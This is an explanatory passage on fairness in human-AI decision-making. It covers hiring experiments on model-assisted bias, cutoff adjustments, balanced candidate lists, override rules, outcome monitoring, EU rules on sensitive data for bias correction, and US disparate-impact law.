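*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the type of model changes the bias in assisted decisions. Online participants read eight real biographies with the names removed and picked the four people in a given occupation, for example the surgeons among a mix of surgeons and physicians. Two of the four correct choices were women. Some participants saw recommendations from a neural network, and others from a simpler model that counts words and ignores their order. The screen looked the same in both cases.

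The table gives the percentage of qualified women selected minus the percentage of qualified men selected. A minus sign means men did better, and an asterisk marks a statistically clear gap. The other two occupations, attorney and professor, had no clear gap in any arrangement.

| | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word-count model alone | People with word-count model |
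|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9* | 11* | 3 | 23* | 15* |
| Teacher | 10* | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Physician | −2 | 9* | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |

Alone, the word-count model had two clear gaps and the neural network had three, so an engineer who only counted those gaps would have preferred the word-count model. But decisions people made with the word-count model still had two clear gaps, while those made with the neural network had none. For paralegals, the gap was smaller when people used the neural network than for either the people or the network alone, which can't happen if people only average the network's predictions with their own.

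Participants went along with 70–81% of the word-count model's wrong recommendations, but only 50–66% of the neural network's. The researchers suggest that people find a word-count model's choices easier to follow, but this is a guess, because participants saw only the choices and no reasons for them. Participants' decisions were less biased with the neural network, but they also found fewer of the right people with it, 61–70% compared with 66–75% with the word-count model. Unaided, they found 52–61%.

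Some of these differences may be noise. A third set of participants, who got random recommendations, favoured men by 13 points when choosing surgeons, although neither the random picks nor unaided people had a clear bias. Still, the experiment gives an employer a good reason to try competing models with its own recruiters before choosing one.

### Moving the cutoff

A lender could leave the model alone and lower the cutoff for group B until 60% of the group's applicants got a favourable recommendation. This takes minutes and works whatever made the scores unequal. Lowering the cutoff changes how many people in group B the model recommends, but not how well it ranks them. If the scores for B are mostly noise, the extra approvals will go to more or less random applicants, and some will default.

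Changing one cutoff for everybody is less contentious. Amsterdam could have raised Smart Check's cutoff and investigated fewer people, though this might not have removed the difference between women and men.

Amsterdam also ran into the conflict between measures of fairness. After the reweighting, the gap between groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another when groups differ in how many members need investigating. The trade-off is much harder to avoid when the correction only moves a cutoff, because that doesn't make the model more accurate.

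### Changing what people see

A recruiter can only choose from the candidates on the list. LinkedIn's recruiting tool therefore reorders its results so that the share of women on each page matches their share among all profiles that fit the search. A stronger version shows equal numbers of women and men.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested lists of this kind with more than 4,900 online participants. Each participant saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 professions and chose four to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to profiles of similar quality and made each list 25%, 50% or 75% female.

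With balanced lists, participants showed no clear preference in ten professions, including some that are overwhelmingly male. Women made up 50% of the plumbers they chose and 47% of the orthopaedic surgeons. With 100 people per list, the study could have missed a preference of three or four percentage points, but not one as large as the imbalance in those jobs. Someone who chooses without regard to gender will pick women about 25% of the time from a list that is a quarter female and about 50% of the time from a balanced list, so for these professions the share of women on the list largely determined the share chosen.

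In the other four professions, changing the proportions on the list did not remove participants' preferences. Women made up 60% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists chosen and 58% of the nannies, but 45% of the dermatologists and 47% of the urologists. Sixteen in 100 participants chose four female obstetrician-gynaecologists, whereas one or two in 100 would do so by chance. In some other professions, male and female participants had opposite preferences, which cancelled out, so a candidate's chances could depend on who was choosing even though the average looked fair.

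The paper also reports that bias disappeared when the analysis included only each participant's first choice. Yet 59% of first choices for obstetrician-gynaecologist were women, almost the same as the 60% across all four choices. More likely, one choice per person provided too little data to detect the bias.

Balanced lists can also create a disparity. Suppose 950 men and 50 women apply to be plumbers, all equally qualified, and the list has room for four of each. A woman's chance of appearing on it is 8%, and a man's is 0.4%. LinkedIn's method avoids this because it aims to make women's share of the list match their share of the matching candidates, but it carries over any bias in who appears in that pool. The participants in the experiment were laypeople advising an imaginary friend, so employers can't assume that their recruiters would choose as evenly.

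### Rules for overrides

Of these corrections, only override rules address the bias that arises when a person treats the same recommendation differently for different groups. An employer can cap overrides, forbid them, or ask for written reasons or a second opinion.

A rule that applies to everyone can still affect groups unequally. If the lender in the original example stopped officers from reversing rejections, approvals would fall from 65% to 57% in group A and from 50% to 45% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 12, but only because approvals fell more in group A, and qualified applicants in both groups would lose loans.

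Limiting overrides discards any information that the person has and the model lacks, and it can enforce a biased recommendation. If the officers had already been compensating for the model's bias, making its recommendations binding would increase the gap from zero to 10 points.

Guidance on when to override the AI requires less knowledge, but it only works if people follow it. The European Commission reports that fairness experts consulted for its Joint Research Centre study wanted oversight designed for the whole system, not just for the individual reviewer.

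### Monitoring final decisions

Monitoring can pick up a disparity from any source. The lender would record, for each group, how often the model recommends approval, how often officers accept that recommendation, and how often they reverse a rejection. If the gap in final decisions grows, the lender can use these rates to see where to look.

Jing Tian, an information systems researcher at Penn State, compares fairness to cybersecurity because an organisation can't settle either with a single inspection (Livingston, 2026, *Q&A*). Tian and colleagues divide a system into three layers: its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents monitor each layer for emerging disparities and test possible fixes, while people judge which disparities matter and approve any change. The framework is designed for automated decisions, so a lender with loan officers would need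 to add the officers' overrides as a fourth layer. It is a proposal for organising the work, not evidence that organising it this way reduces disparities.

Monitoring is slow in small organisations because they take longer to collect enough cases to detect a gap. With 200 applicants in each group, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates is more than 9 points, so a 7-point gap falls within it. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 4 points. The selective labels problem also remains.

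Many organisations also don't know which group their applicants belong to. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists this missing information among the main problems for legal investigators.

### May a correction use race or gender?

Several of these corrections need data on protected traits such as race, gender or ethnicity. Supporters argue that nobody can find or repair a disparity without knowing who is in each group. The result of Gillis and colleagues adds to their case, since group-specific predictions can sometimes correct a user's false beliefs. Opponents object that discrimination law forbids treating people differently by race, and that sensitive data can leak or be used for other purposes.

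A lender might use group data in three ways, with legal risk generally rising from the first to the last. It might use the data only to check its decisions. It might use the data to build a better model that doesn't take the data as an input, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted by nationality. Or it might apply a different rule to each group, such as a lower cutoff for group B.

The National Law Review notes that EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Gender is not a special category. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. A regulation adopted by the European Union in July 2026 added Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI.

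The permission applies only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't serve the same purpose. The organisation has to restrict access to the data, pseudonymise them, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have one when the Act's main requirements start to apply.

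These safeguards make continuous monitoring harder. A bank that deletes ethnicity data after correcting a bias may be unable to tell whether the bias has come back, as it did in Amsterdam. The ban on sharing also complicates outside audits, though Amsterdam got around a similar obstacle by running the journalists' tests itself and giving them only the totals. Article 4a permits a bank to process data, but it does not authorise the bank to set a lower cutoff for one ethnic group.

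American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice unjustifiably harms a group, whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains that some statutes cover both, including Title VII, the main law on discrimination at work.

An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Title VII also bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests.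 *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers whether a machine-learning model counts as such a test.

*Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that the law permits more than this suggests. If an employer notices harm to one group and responds by revising its process or removing an unnecessary barrier for everyone, that change does not treat anyone differently by race. On this view, replacing a biased label would be lawful even if a racial disparity prompted the change.

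The Justice Department now takes a much narrower view of disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that a disparate impact should create liability only when it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance. According to de Kervor and Levine, a second opinion issued three days later found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. These opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind the courts.

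The first opinion accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination, but it also implies that an employer who adopts that alternative to reduce the racial gap might be discriminating. It is therefore safer to justify a change by accuracy wherever possible. The health algorithm's new label would be easy to justify this way because it predicted illness better, but a lower cutoff for one group would not. The opinion also stresses that Title VII protects majority and minority groups alike, so an employer whose correction left group A 6 points behind could face a claim from group A.

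### Which strategy fits which diagnosis

The table compares repairing the model with making its recommendations binding for four lenders. All four receive equally qualified applicants, and officers treat group A as in the original example. A minus sign means the gap favours group B.

| Diagnosis | Gap now | Model repaired | Recommendations binding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, officers treat both groups alike | 7.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
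| Fair model, officers favour A | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased model, officers favour A | 15 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Biased model, officers compensate for it | 0 | −6 | 10 | 0 |

Fixing the model first makes sense when it gives equally qualified people different recommendations and officers treat those recommendations alike. It is also the easiest change to make across a large organisation. But it does little about users' own preferences. Professionals who used the Joint Research Centre's fair model still favoured Germans.

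Limiting overrides is the right response when the recommendations are fair, the overrides are unfair, and records show that overrides don't improve decisions. Without evidence on all three, limiting overrides is risky, because in two of the four rows it makes the gap larger.

Doing both looks best in the last column partly because the example assumes a perfect repair and officers who know nothing useful. In practice, the lender would lose any useful knowledge its officers had. In Europe, it would also have to meet the conditions for solely automated decisions.

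Managing the whole system by its outcomes suits lenders in the last two rows, where the model and the officers both matter, and lenders that can't tell which row they are in. The lender changes one thing at a time, watches final decisions, and is ready to reverse the change. This is slower, and a failed change will harm some applicants. The lender would also have to track repayment as well as the gap, because officers told only to close the gap could do so by approving applicants from group B regardless of whether they are likely to repay.

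The same monitoring should continue if an organisation withdraws its model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
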